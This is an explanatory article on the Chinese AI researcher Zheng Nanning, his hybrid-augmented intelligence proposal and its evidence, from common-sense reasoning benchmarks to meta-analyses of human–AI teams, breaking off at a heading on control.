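# Zheng Nanning: hybrid-augmented intelligence and his views on general AI

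## Zheng Nanning's career to 2016 and the ideas needed to follow his work

Zheng Nanning (郑南宁) is a Chinese engineer who works on robotics and on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. He is a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, in north-west China, and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Outside his field, he is known mostly for lecturing on AI on 25 April 2025 to the Politburo, the small group of leaders at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the only other expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI up to that spring was Gao Wen of Peking University, in 2018. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* also describes the 2025 meeting as the Politburo's second on the subject.

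The invitation is a good reason to study Zheng's views, but it is weak evidence that he influenced the leadership's thinking. According to ChinaTalk, Party staff choose the lecturer and then work with him, sometimes for months and through as many as three rehearsals, until the talk fits the leader's priorities. If so, the choice of Zheng shows what kind of AI scientist the leadership wanted to hear.

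### From Xi'an to Keio and back

Zheng was born in 1952 and comes from Nanjing, according to China Vitae, an online directory of prominent Chinese figures. The most reliable dates for his education are in *T-ITS Editorial Board Members*, a set of biographies from IEEE ITSS, the transport society of the international engineers' association IEEE. He graduated from the electrical engineering department of Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1975, then earned a master's degree there in information and control engineering in 1981 and a doctorate in electrical engineering from Keio University in Japan in 1985. ChinaTalk calls the 1975 qualification a bachelor's degree; IEEE ITSS says only that he graduated. Xi'an Jiaotong University's staff record dates his employment from October 1975, so he has spent his whole career there.

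Zheng went to Japan in 1981. In a 2016 interview with China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, he described that period as a time of upsurge in AI. His university reprinted the interview on its news site as *聚焦西安交大人工智能研究* ("Focus on AI research at Xi'an Jiaotong University"). Zheng returned to China in 1985, shortly before the country made AI a priority in its five-year plan for 1986–90. In 1986 he and a colleague, Xuan Guorong, founded the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. Xuan directed it for the first two years, and Zheng was its director by the time of the interview.

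China Vitae lists Zheng as lecturer and then associate professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University between 1985 and 1990, vice-dean of its electronics school until 1995, and vice-president of the university from 1999. The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected him in 1999. According to IEEE ITSS, he was president of the university from 2003 to 2014, became an IEEE Fellow in 2005, and became president of the Chinese Association of Automation in 2013. According to his university profile, he also received a national grant for distinguished young scientists in 1995 and a young scientist prize in 1996, and in 2000 his team was among the first "innovative research groups" funded by the National Natural Science Foundation of China.

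ChinaTalk lists Zheng as chief scientist for information science in the 863 programme, a state programme for high technology, but this post is less certain than the rest of his curriculum vitae. In a 2006 speech, Ma Songde, then a vice-minister of science, described the programme as the country's most important and most influential of its kind, aimed at technologies that bear on long-term development and national security (Ma (2006), in *马颂德副部长在“十五”863计划总结汇报会上的讲话*). The post would therefore have put Zheng close to the centre of state research planning. But ChinaTalk is the only source for it, and its account is anonymous and gives no dates. IEEE ITSS lists several of his other national appointments but not this one, and no university or academy biography confirms it. The claim is still plausible, because the two other posts ChinaTalk names in the same sentence check out. These are the university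 presidency and a seat on the first expert committee advising the state on informatization, which is confirmed by the World Robot Conference's speaker page, *ZHENG Nanning*.

In these years Zheng worked mostly on computer vision. His institute studied the statistics of images, modelled the early stages of human vision and designed chips for processing pictures. By 2016, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University, the institute had taken on 51 national projects and held 88 patents. It also built a visual measurement system for Aolong-1, a spacecraft that flew on a Long March 7 rocket in June 2016. His systems had to cope with cameras, poor light and moving objects, and this shows in what he says about intelligence. He tends to start from perception, while many people who come to AI through language start from conversation or reasoning.

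### Machine learning, general AI and autonomy

Most of this work relies on **machine learning**. Instead of writing the rules directly, as in an ordinary program, an engineer writes a program with many adjustable values, called parameters, and a procedure for changing them when the answers are wrong. For example, to train a program to pick out pedestrians in images from a car's camera, people label thousands of photographs as showing a pedestrian or not. The program classifies each photograph, and the procedure compares the answer with the label and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error on that photograph. After enough rounds, the program usually does well on new photographs if they resemble the old ones.

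Engineers call this supervised learning because people supply the right answers. Zheng's first complaint about the AI of 2016 was that it depended on people in this way. He told China Daily that a machine learning a new skill has to start almost from nothing and needs people's help. He wanted machines that could use what they had already learned "to make richer inferences from a very small amount of training data", according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's reprint of the remark.

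A **neural network** is one kind of program that can learn this way. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice of f replaces any negative sum with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 2 and −1, and b = −0.5, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the unit outputs 1. If the first weight is lowered to 0.5, the sum is −0.5 and the unit outputs 0. The weights and constants are the parameters. Training works backwards from the error at the last layer, calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A large network has billions of weights, and what it has learned is spread across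 them, so its makers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

A **large language model** is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and training penalises it more when it gave a lower probability to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and about 0.69 for 0.5. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, or by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the passage and repeats. ChatGPT brought such models to the general public in November 2022, so nothing Zheng said up to 2016 was about them.

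ChinaTalk thinks these models have arguably since met Zheng's complaint, because they learn from unlabelled text and can pick up a new task from a short prompt. The text supplies its own right answers, so the first stage of training needs little human teaching, and a finished model can indeed manage a new task from a few examples. But this is only half of what Zheng asked for. He also wanted inference from very little data, and these models first train on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. Whether they count as learning from a small sample depends on whether that earlier training is included.

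**Narrow AI** does one kind of task. The standard example in 2016 was AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which beat the South Korean professional Lee Se-dol that March but could do nothing else. **General AI**, often shortened to AGI (通用人工智能 in Chinese), means a machine that can learn and solve problems across the range that people can. The boundary is not sharp, because today's language models do far more than one task and researchers disagree about how wide the range must be, how reliable the machine must be within it, and whether physical skills count.

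Reacting to AlphaGo, Zheng told China Daily that Go was hard but much easier than capturing an accurate picture of the real world, and that it would take decades or longer for machines to close the gap with people in that kind of understanding. Go players can see the entire board and the rules never change, whereas a driver cannot see a child behind a parked van. In the newspaper's original version of the interview (Lu and Ma, 2016), Zheng named AI that can handle incomplete information as a main frontier of research. His forecast concerns machines understanding the world as people do, which is narrower than general AI and harder to test, and he attached no probability to it.

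A machine is **autonomous** to the extent that it acts without a person deciding each step, but people use the word for quite different things. A driverless taxi chooses when to brake and which lane to take, while the passenger chooses the destination. A machine that also set its own goals would be autonomous in a much stronger sense. Neither sense requires the machine to be conscious or to have feelings. Autonomy also differs from being out of control. A system may run unattended for days and still stop as soon as its operator tells it to, while a simple machine with a jammed switch may keep running.

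Zheng's early statements do not draw these distinctions. In the 2016 interview he said that increasingly powerful AI must "remain completely under human control". Taken strictly, that could mean a person approving every action, but it could equally mean a working off switch and a clear owner. The two readings would lead to very different machines.

### The evidence for his views

Nobody has published the text of the Politburo lecture. The official readout, which the newsletter Sinocism translated in full, has one sentence on Zheng's part, reporting that he explained the topic and offered recommendations. The rest is mainly Xi Jinping's remarks, which are evidence of Xi's views rather than Zheng's. An account of Zheng's views therefore has to rely on other sources, which vary a good deal in quality.

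TopSciNet's *Zheng, Nanning* (2025), an automated ranking of researchers, counts 551 papers on which he is the sole, first or last author. He is the sole or first author of 32, including 4 he wrote alone, and the last author of the other 519. Such counts can confuse people with similar names, but the proportions are typical for the head of a large engineering group, where the senior person is usually listed last and whoever did most of the work is usually listed first. The publication list on Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Nanning Zheng* page shows the same pattern in recent work. A 2025 paper on detecting objects in images and a January 2026 paper on motion each have five authors, with Zheng last.

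His name on a paper is therefore good evidence that he accepts its general argument, but weak evidence that he chose any particular phrase. Most of these papers are technical and don't discuss general AI or human control. The few that matter here are broad articles that set out a research program, above all those on hybrid-augmented intelligence, his name for AI that includes people in its operation or builds a model of human thinking into its design. Even in these articles, an idea that recurs with different co-authors and when he speaks alone is safer to attribute to him than one that appears once.

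Talks are a more direct source for Zheng's views. ChinaTalk mentions slides from a 2023 lecture on machine behaviour and embodied intelligence, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. Slides are usually the speaker's own work, but they are terse, and a heading without the spoken explanation can be read in several ways.

Press interviews with Zheng pass through other people before publication, so they are usable for the gist of his views but not very reliable for his exact wording. The best-known line of the 2016 interview, that AI is the study of making machines "think" and act like human beings, is the reporters' paraphrase, with only the word "think" in quotation marks. Lu and Ma quote Zheng directly as defining robustness as adaptability to "users' errors, target deviation, error model and even non-modeling objects". The English is unnatural and obscures a sensible list. He probably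 meant mistakes by users, wrongly specified goals, a wrong model of the world, and things that the model leaves out altogether. The university's reprint also garbles the start of the quotation about "decades or even longer".

Many of the sources are in Chinese, and even official translations can be unreliable. ChinaTalk points out that Xinhua, the state news agency, translated Xi's phrase "international public good" as "global public good" in its English report on the 2025 session. The two phrases differ in Chinese and arguably describe different policies. Translations of Zheng's remarks deserve at least as much caution.

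The last group of sources is other people's summaries. The ChinaTalk profile is the most detailed in English, and it is broadly faithful to the 2016 interview where the two overlap. Its author is anonymous, however, and it contains small errors, such as dating AlphaGo's victory over Lee to November 2016, two months after China Daily had reported it as past. Its broader judgements should be treated with more caution. It describes both Politburo lecturers, Zheng and Gao, as vocal on the risks of AI. It supports this for Gao with a 2021 paper he co-wrote on the security risks of general AI, but for Zheng it cites only remarks that many scientists would make if a reporter asked, such as his comparison of AI to a double-edged sword.

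It is unclear how freely Zheng speaks. He ran a state university for eleven years, and ChinaTalk finds his public comments closely aligned with Xi's approach to AI. When he repeats an official formula, readers learn little about his private convictions. But he called for complete human control in September 2016, before the government published its national AI development plan in 2017, so on that point at least he cannot have been reciting the plan.

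## 2017: the argument that machines cannot completely replace people

In February 2017, five months after his interview with China Daily, Zheng set out his main idea in full in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, a survey he wrote with Liu, Ren and six other researchers. They claimed that "no matter how intelligent machines are, they are unable to completely replace humans" (Zheng, Liu and Ren, 2017), and proposed hybrid-augmented intelligence as their answer to that limit. Xi'an Jiaotong University's database lists the survey as a peer-reviewed review article, with 373 citations in the academic index Scopus as of April 2026.

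The claim that machines cannot completely replace people covers every machine that anyone could build, whereas engineers usually make claims about the machines they have. The Chinese abstract also refers to machines "of any degree of intelligence" (任何智能程度的机器), so the wording isn't a translation error. The two abstracts give different reasons for the claim. In Chinese, uncertainty, fragility and open-endedness all describe the problems that people face. In English, uncertainty and vulnerability describe human life, and only open-endedness describes the problems. The Chinese version is the better argument because a researcher can test a machine on an uncertain problem. The vulnerability of human life is a reason for care, but it doesn't limit what a machine can do.

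### Strength, extension and capability

Zheng and his co-authors judge progress in AI by its strength, extension and capability. The most natural reading is that strength is how well a machine does a task, extension is how wide a range of tasks it covers, and capability is what kinds of things it can do at all, such as learning from a few examples or using common sense. AlphaGo, for example, was very strong at Go but had almost no extension.

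Keeping the measures apart helps to explain the survey's view that general AI won't come from simply combining existing methods. Suppose an engineer bundles a Go program, a face recogniser and a translator, and adds a switch that sends each job to the right one. The bundle has a larger extension than any of its parts because it covers three tasks instead of one. But it still has the gaps its parts share. It can't do a fourth task, and if each part needed a huge number of examples to learn its job, so will any new part.

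This argument works well against bundles, but the makers of today's language models instead trained one network on enormous amounts of varied text, and it learned a wide range of tasks from that training. Whether this counts as an existing method is debatable. Neural networks and most of the training techniques were decades old in February 2017, but Google researchers didn't publish the Transformer, the network design behind these models, until that June. Zheng's claim is too loose to decide between a defender who says the Transformer was the new idea general AI needed and a critic who says the idea was modest and scale accounted for the rest.

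### Rowboats and light switches

Zheng and his co-authors base their argument against full replacement on the kind of problem people face. Unlike a Go player, a doctor or a parent deals with situations in which nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, some information is missing, and the goal may change partway through. They support this point with two old difficulties from AI research.

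The **qualification problem** is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, met it when he tried to give a program common sense by writing its knowledge as sentences of logic. *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible with each other. However long the list gets, someone can add another item, and a rule with hundreds of conditions is useless to a program that must check them all before acting. McCarthy imagined giving a river-crossing puzzle to a dunce, who suggests using a bridge that nobody mentioned, then a helicopter, and then objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

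People assume that a boat will work unless they know of something wrong with it. McCarthy turned this habit into a formal rule, circumscription, by which a program assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If it then learns of a leak, it withdraws the conclusion that the boat is usable. Ordinary logic can't do this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion that already followed. McCarthy was proposing a way for machines to have common sense, so he didn't think it was beyond them.

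The **ramification problem** is about the indirect effects of an action. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997), which Zheng and his co-authors cite, begins with someone flipping a switch. The only direct effect is that the switch moves. But the light goes out, somebody in the dark runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the television implodes and sets off the fire alarm.

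Writing every consequence into the rule for the switch quickly becomes impractical. Thielscher considers a switch shared by n circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. A bulb lights only if both of its switches are on, so the effect of flipping the shared switch depends on the positions of all the others. A complete rulebook needs one rule for each combination of positions, or 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules in total, which is 4 for one circuit and 2,048 for ten.

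A program cannot always work out the consequences of an action from general laws alone. Suppose a light is on exactly when two switches are both on. Switch 2 is on, switch 1 and the light are off, and someone flips switch 1. The situation now breaks the law, and either turning on the light or moving switch 2 to "off" would satisfy it again. The law alone doesn't determine which should happen. Thielscher therefore adds the direction of causation. A change in switch 1 causes the light to change if switch 2 is on, but never causes switch 2 to move. The program applies such causal links one at a time until the situation satisfies every law again.

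Zheng and his co-authors list causal models among the things they want to build into machines, so they took the same lesson from this work. But the ramification problem is odd evidence for their larger claim, because the source they cite for it offers a solution.

Neither problem shows that machines must fall short of people. Both concern how hard it is to write complete rules, and people have no complete rules either. They row across rivers without first ruling out every possible hazard. The two problems do support the more modest claim that any person or machine acting in an open world will sometimes meet a condition or a consequence that it didn't foresee. This is an equally good reason to have someone check a machine's work or a person's. A human checker helps most when people and machines make different mistakes, which matters for Zheng's proposal that a machine should pass a case to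 a person when its confidence is low.

### Describing the brain

Zheng and his co-authors also argue that formal systems, meaning fixed symbols with exact rules for handling them, are limited in how well they can describe the brain. This is plausible, since nobody has such a description. But their conclusion also depends on assuming that a machine has to describe the brain in order to do what the brain does. A pocket calculator multiplies without any theory of how people learn to multiply. A neural network does run on exact arithmetic, but it learns its task from examples, so the failure of hand-written rules is weak evidence about what it can do.

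The premise is also awkward for one of the authors' two kinds of hybrid-augmented intelligence, which embeds a model of human thinking in the machine. Such a model is itself a formal system, so if formal systems describe the brain too poorly to be of use, embedding one won't help much. A partial model can probably be useful even if it leaves a lot out, but then the limits of formal description don't set a firm limit on machines.

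### Who ought to decide

The remaining premise is that people, whom machines serve, are the final judges of what a machine's results are worth. A patient may know much less medicine than her surgeon, but she decides whether to have the operation. She would still decide if a machine became a better surgeon than any person. No test score could refute this premise, because it doesn't depend on what machines can do.

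That makes the claim about rights the only premise that can support a conclusion beginning "no matter how intelligent". Complaints that machines need too many examples or lack common sense describe only the machines of 2017.

Because the conclusion rests on authority, it is narrower than it sounds. Even if machines did nearly all the work, they would not have completely replaced people as long as people chose the aims and judged the results. The premise also supports "should not" better than "cannot". A company might hand its decisions to a machine because the machine is cheaper, whether or not it should. Zheng's 2016 demand for complete human control would have had little point if machines were unable to do without people.

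### The capability claims after nine years

The claims about what machines can do can be tested. Zheng and his co-authors found the machines of the time weak at learning from few examples, using common sense, handling unstructured information and coping with changing problems.

The complaint about unstructured information has held up least well. Programs that reasoned about actions used to need a person to translate each situation into a formal language. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, gave language models the problems in ordinary English. In one set of questions about stacking blocks, the model had to judge whether a given description would be true after a series of moves. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 94.7% correctly. It scored 100% when Wu and Liu had it extract the starting situation from the text and update it one move at a time before answering.

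Results on their harder problems were more mixed. In a puzzle domain called Mystery, GPT-4o got 45.5% of the questions about the effects of actions right when it answered directly, and 91.3% with the step-by-step method. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model also from 2024, improved from 52.2% to 100%. But on the same kind of question in a domain about depots, the method lowered the score of the small model GPT-4o-mini from 58.1% to 44.2%. Systems released in 2026 are much stronger at reasoning puzzles and at long jobs on a computer, so the low scores from 2024 don't show the limits of current systems.

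Wu and Liu's analysis of the errors gives some support to Zheng. They trace the errors to the qualification and ramification problems and to the related **frame problem**, which is working out what an action leaves unchanged. The problems that troubled the logicians therefore also occur in systems that learn from text. The models' high scores need to be read with care, because the researchers' instructions described in plain language what every action in each domain requires and what it does. A perfect score shows that a model can follow a known list of conditions, but it doesn't show that the model can handle the problem McCarthy's dunce raised, which is that no such list is ever finished.

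In the same experiments, DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 52.2% on the Mystery questions about effects when Wu and Liu told it to reason step by step, but reached 91.3% with two worked examples in its instructions. Two examples helped GPT-4o much less, raising its score from 45.5% to 52.2%, and GPT-4o-mini dropped from 52.2% to 39.1%. Stated without qualification, the 2017 complaint that machines can't learn from a few examples is out of date, unless the models' earlier training counts as part of the learning.

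The complaint holds up best on common sense, and the best recent evidence is a question about a car wash. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all answered that he should walk. This is an example of the qualification problem, because washing a car at a car wash requires the car to be there, and people leave that unstated. Months later, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave examples of Gemini and DeepSeek making the same mistake. One of the two answers did mention a case for driving, but only if the user had trouble walking.

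*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on six wordings of the question, with the car wash 100 metres away, and on two other scenarios that also hide a condition. It compared the probabilities each model gave to the two answers when it had to answer at once, without reasoning first. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings, at average odds from about 9 to 1 to roughly a million to 1. Over the three scenarios, these six got 9 of 108 prompts right. GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, got 16 of 18.

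The researchers also varied the distance. Someone who sees the catch will answer "drive" whether the car wash is 10 metres or 10 kilometres away. All seven models, including the one that usually got the answer right, shifted from walking to driving as the distance grew, along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car moved the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. So it did affect the models' answers, but they weighed it against the short distance when it should have settled the matter.

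Wording can make a large difference. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a short set of instructions called STAR, the job-interview acronym for situation, task, action and result. With these instructions alone, the model recommended driving in 20 of 20 trials, and in 100 of 100 when the researchers repeated the test. With the same instructions inside two longer prompts of the kind that commercial products use, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 trials. In the version that scored 6, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving. The researchers scored the answers by matching set phrases, so a few may be misclassified, though hardly enough to explain a gap between 0 and 100%.

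The model evidently has the relevant knowledge, since the right instructions bring it out every time, but it does not use that knowledge reliably. This is a different fault from the one Zheng and his co-authors described in 2017, though the two look much the same to someone deciding whether to let a machine run unsupervised. The evidence is limited to one riddle and a few similar ones, and it is becoming less useful. The original post drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News alone, so later models may well have the answer in their training text, and a correct answer will then prove little.

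Some researchers expect experience to close the gap. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025), a position paper, proposes that machines learn the conditions of an action by trial and error and handle the rest with probabilities. McCarthy had already objected to relying on probabilities here, because people never think of the sea monster at all and so can't assign it a probability. The car-wash question produced this kind of failure with the worst-performing prompt in the Sonnet 4.6 tests, where none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be there. With the other long prompt, the model mentioned this requirement but still gave the wrong advice. Better probabilities might help with the second kind of failure, but the first requires a way to bring up the right facts.

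The claim about changing problems is the hardest to assess. The trucks in Wu and Liu's tests move, but their capabilities stay fixed. Today's AI agents can complete long programming tasks in which errors appear midway and the plan must be revised, which no system could do in 2017. The claim is therefore largely out of date for digital work. Physical work is a separate question, which Zheng addresses in his later writing on robots.

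### The goal of machines that think like people

The survey's abstract begins by stating that the long-term goal of AI is to make machines learn and think like human beings. The wording is close to the title of an article in the survey's bibliography, "Building machines that learn and think like people", by the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and his colleagues. At first sight, this goal undermines the abstract's next sentence, which argues that machines cannot completely replace people because human problems are uncertain and open-ended. People cope with such problems, so a machine that truly thought like a person would cope with them too.

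The best defence is that the goal concerns how a machine works, while the denial concerns the place of people among machines. On this reading, Zheng can want machines to become as capable as possible and still hold that people set the aims and judge the results. This also fits his 2016 demand for human control, which makes most sense for machines that might otherwise act alone. A weaker defence is that the goal can be approached but never reached. Nothing in the abstract excludes this, but it makes "cannot" depend on a forecast about technology, and the forecasts of 2017 have not held up well.

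The case against Zheng is that the abstract gives the wrong reason why machines cannot completely replace people. It attributes the limit to the nature of human problems and leaves out the premise that people are the judges of value. Readers who take it literally will conclude that people are needed because machines aren't good enough, and will expect that need to shrink as machines improve. Progress in one kind of hybrid intelligence even reduces the need for the other, because a machine with a better built-in model of human thinking has to pass fewer cases to a person.

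The statements are consistent if the argument rests on the premise about values. Someone who rejects that premise, or thinks a good enough machine could judge value as well as a person, has little reason left to accept the "no matter how intelligent" claim. Zheng and his co-authors devote most of their effort to the claims about capability, which later machines have gradually weakened.

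## 2017: how human-in-the-loop intelligence works, and when it helps

In their 2017 survey, Zheng and colleagues propose human-in-the-loop hybrid-augmented intelligence as a way to decide which machine results people should judge. They define it as an intelligent model that requires human interaction. A person is always part of the system and influences the outcome by giving a further judgement when the computer produces a result with low confidence. By their definition, this also lets the system deal with problems that machine learning can't easily handle by itself.

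Under this definition, the person is "always" part of the system but acts only when the machine is unsure. The machine works alone the rest of the time.

### The loop, step by step

The survey's diagram shows the design as a loop that starts with training. Engineers train a model on labelled examples, such as the photographs of pedestrians, and then give it new cases. For each one, the model produces an answer and a **confidence score**, its estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

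A neural network that sorts cases into categories usually produces one number for each category, and the numbers add up to 1. For a chest X-ray, it might give 0.55 to pneumonia, 0.35 to a tumour and 0.10 to healthy lungs. The highest number can serve as the confidence score. Engineers choose a threshold, say 0.90, and the system sends any X-ray that scores below it, like this one, to a person. For the rest, it uses the network's answer.

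The person's answer becomes the system's answer for that case. It also goes into the training data and the knowledge base, the store of facts and rules the system uses. The next round of training therefore includes the cases that were hard for the machine, and if the loop works, the machine will need help with fewer of them.

Zheng and his co-authors apply the idea to fields including medical diagnosis and public security. A hospital system would train on past patients with confirmed diagnoses. It would handle a typical case of pneumonia by itself and pass an odd combination of symptoms to a doctor, whose diagnosis would become a new training example. A public-security system would look for abnormal events, for instance in camera footage, and pass uncertain cases to an officer. Driving shared between a person and a car fits the same scheme, but the person has far less time to respond.

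Adding a person's answers to the training data is much safer in a hospital than in security work, because a biopsy or the course of the illness often shows whether the doctor was right. When an officer judges a man suspicious, nobody may ever find out whether the man was planning anything. The officer's guess still goes into the training data as fact, and the machine learns to repeat it with more confidence.

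### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's program reads 1,000 scans, with high confidence on 800 and low confidence on 200. The table shows what happens to the scans under several versions of the arrangement. All the figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Right on the 800 confident scans | Right on the 200 doubtful scans | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine answers everything | 784 (98%) | 120 (60%) | 90.4% |
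| Doctors take the doubtful scans | 784 (98%) | 180 (90%) | 96.4% |
| Doctors take the doubtful scans, but the machine's confidence is misplaced | 720 (90%) | 180 (90%) | 90.0% |
| A better machine answers everything | 784 (98%) | 190 (95%) | 97.4% |
| Doctors take the doubtful scans from the better machine | 784 (98%) | 180 (90%) | 96.4% |

In the second row, the doctors add 60 right answers while reading only a fifth of the scans. The gain depends on how many cases the machine hands over and on how much better people are at those particular cases:

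gain = share handed over × (people's accuracy − machine's accuracy)

Here that is 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The machine's accuracy on the 800 confident scans doesn't appear in the formula, so handing over the other scans can't make up for misplaced confidence. In the third row, the machine is as confident as before but makes 80 errors on those 800 scans instead of 16, and no doctor sees any of them. Total accuracy drops slightly below the machine's score alone in the first row.

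The loop won't correct this fault over time either, because only the doubtful cases come back with a person's answer. The obvious fix, which the survey's loop doesn't include, is to have a doctor check a random sample of the confident answers. In a sample of 50, she would expect to find one error if the machine were 98% accurate and five if it were 90% accurate.

The last two rows show the opposite problem. The machine has become better than the doctors at the doubtful scans, so keeping the old threshold and handing these scans over now results in 10 fewer right answers, although the doctors are as good as they ever were. A score is **calibrated** if answers with a score of 0.9 turn out right about 90% of the time, and likewise for other scores. With a calibrated score, the machine should hand over a case only if a person is more likely than the machine to get it right.

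Such a rule can still leave useful work for people. Suppose the better machine's 10 errors in 200 scans all fall among 40 that its score picks out. The machine gets 30 of those 40 right. Doctors who read only those scans would get 36 right, raising total accuracy to 98.0%, better than the machine alone or the old arrangement. This requires a score that can identify those scans and regular measurement of the doctors' accuracy.

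### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

*Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a book chapter from Zhejiang University and Zheng's own Xi'an Jiaotong University, defines hybrid-augmented intelligence as integrating human intelligence into a machine to form a system "which is stronger than human or machine alone". Because success is part of the definition, a hospital can't use it to predict whether a system it is about to buy will work. The question is how often real combinations of people and machines meet the definition.

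Researchers call it augmentation when a human-AI combination outperforms the person working alone, and synergy when it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested for both by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, the combinations clearly outperformed people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

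The average combines two opposite results, which resemble the last rows of the table. In experiments where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). The researchers describe one experiment that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at each. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%, which is less than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

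These experiments are an imperfect test of Zheng's loop. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. In his design, the machine settles the cases it is confident about, and the person never sees them. Vaccaro and her colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence, but that is little evidence about using confidence to choose who answers. Only 3 of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their results were positive on average (g = 0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is consistent with anything from a loss to a large gain.

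The 2024 analysis also covers dated technology, since most of the AI systems in it were older than today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the same studies and found that most had overlooked ways of helping people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. It found tentative evidence of better results in studies that gave this feedback. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when people also got feedback, and with negative synergy when they didn't. In Zheng's loop, corrections go from the person to the machine, so the doctor in the worked example teaches the program 200 times but may never learn which 20 of her own answers were wrong.

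The most recent evidence covers generative AI, a newer kind of system that writes text or makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers on it. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results also allowed a comparison with AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the gap to −0.20.

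AI agents did nearly all of this second analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system, from a different company, agreed with 90% of the first decisions about which papers to keep and 83% of the later ones. It found no wrong figures in another 30 papers. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, but errors of that size are unlikely to turn a clear deficit into a gain.

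Combinations of people and AI did better, by both standards, when they divided the labour. This favours Zheng, because his loop is a way of dividing labour. The researchers treat the result as exploratory because they made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, and because the experiments that divided the labour may also have differed from the others in other ways.

The pattern is similar in medicine, one of the survey's examples. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published from 2015 to 2025, found that most reported benefits from teams of people and AI, usually on short-term measures of task performance and seldom on patient outcomes.

 

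*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. Clinicians working with the AI made their diagnoses separately from it, and the AI then wrote a synthesis that pointed out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it came second, against 75% for those with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the teams wasn't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the clinicians either lowered or improved on its performance. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* found the same order, with 33.80 points for the AI alone, 33.62 for doctors with AI and 28.97 for doctors alone, but it used only five cases.

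Results can differ for written work. In a single-centre study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations of end-of-life care. They rated AI drafts revised by a doctor higher than both unrevised AI drafts and texts doctors wrote alone. An estimated 85.4% of the revised drafts' scores were 4 or higher, against 64.6% for the doctors' texts and 53.3% for the unrevised drafts. Revising a draft differs from accepting or rejecting a diagnosis because the doctor can keep the good parts and replace the bad ones.

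The form of the hand-over may matter too. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies in health care. Human-AI teams outperformed both the human and the AI alone less often than expected, and they did better when clinicians weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. This counts against Zheng's loop, which hands over in sequence, unless hand-overs that depend on confidence work better than hand-overs in general. The same source mentions a randomised comparison in which teams screening cancer patients for clinical trials matched the accuracy of manual review in much less time, a benefit that comparing accuracy alone would miss.

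These results support keeping a person in the loop for work in which people still handle the doubtful cases better than the machine, but they give little support to the idea that adding a person generally makes a system stronger. A hospital would have to measure how well its doctors, its machine and the two together perform, and repeat the measurements after each upgrade.

### The claim about control

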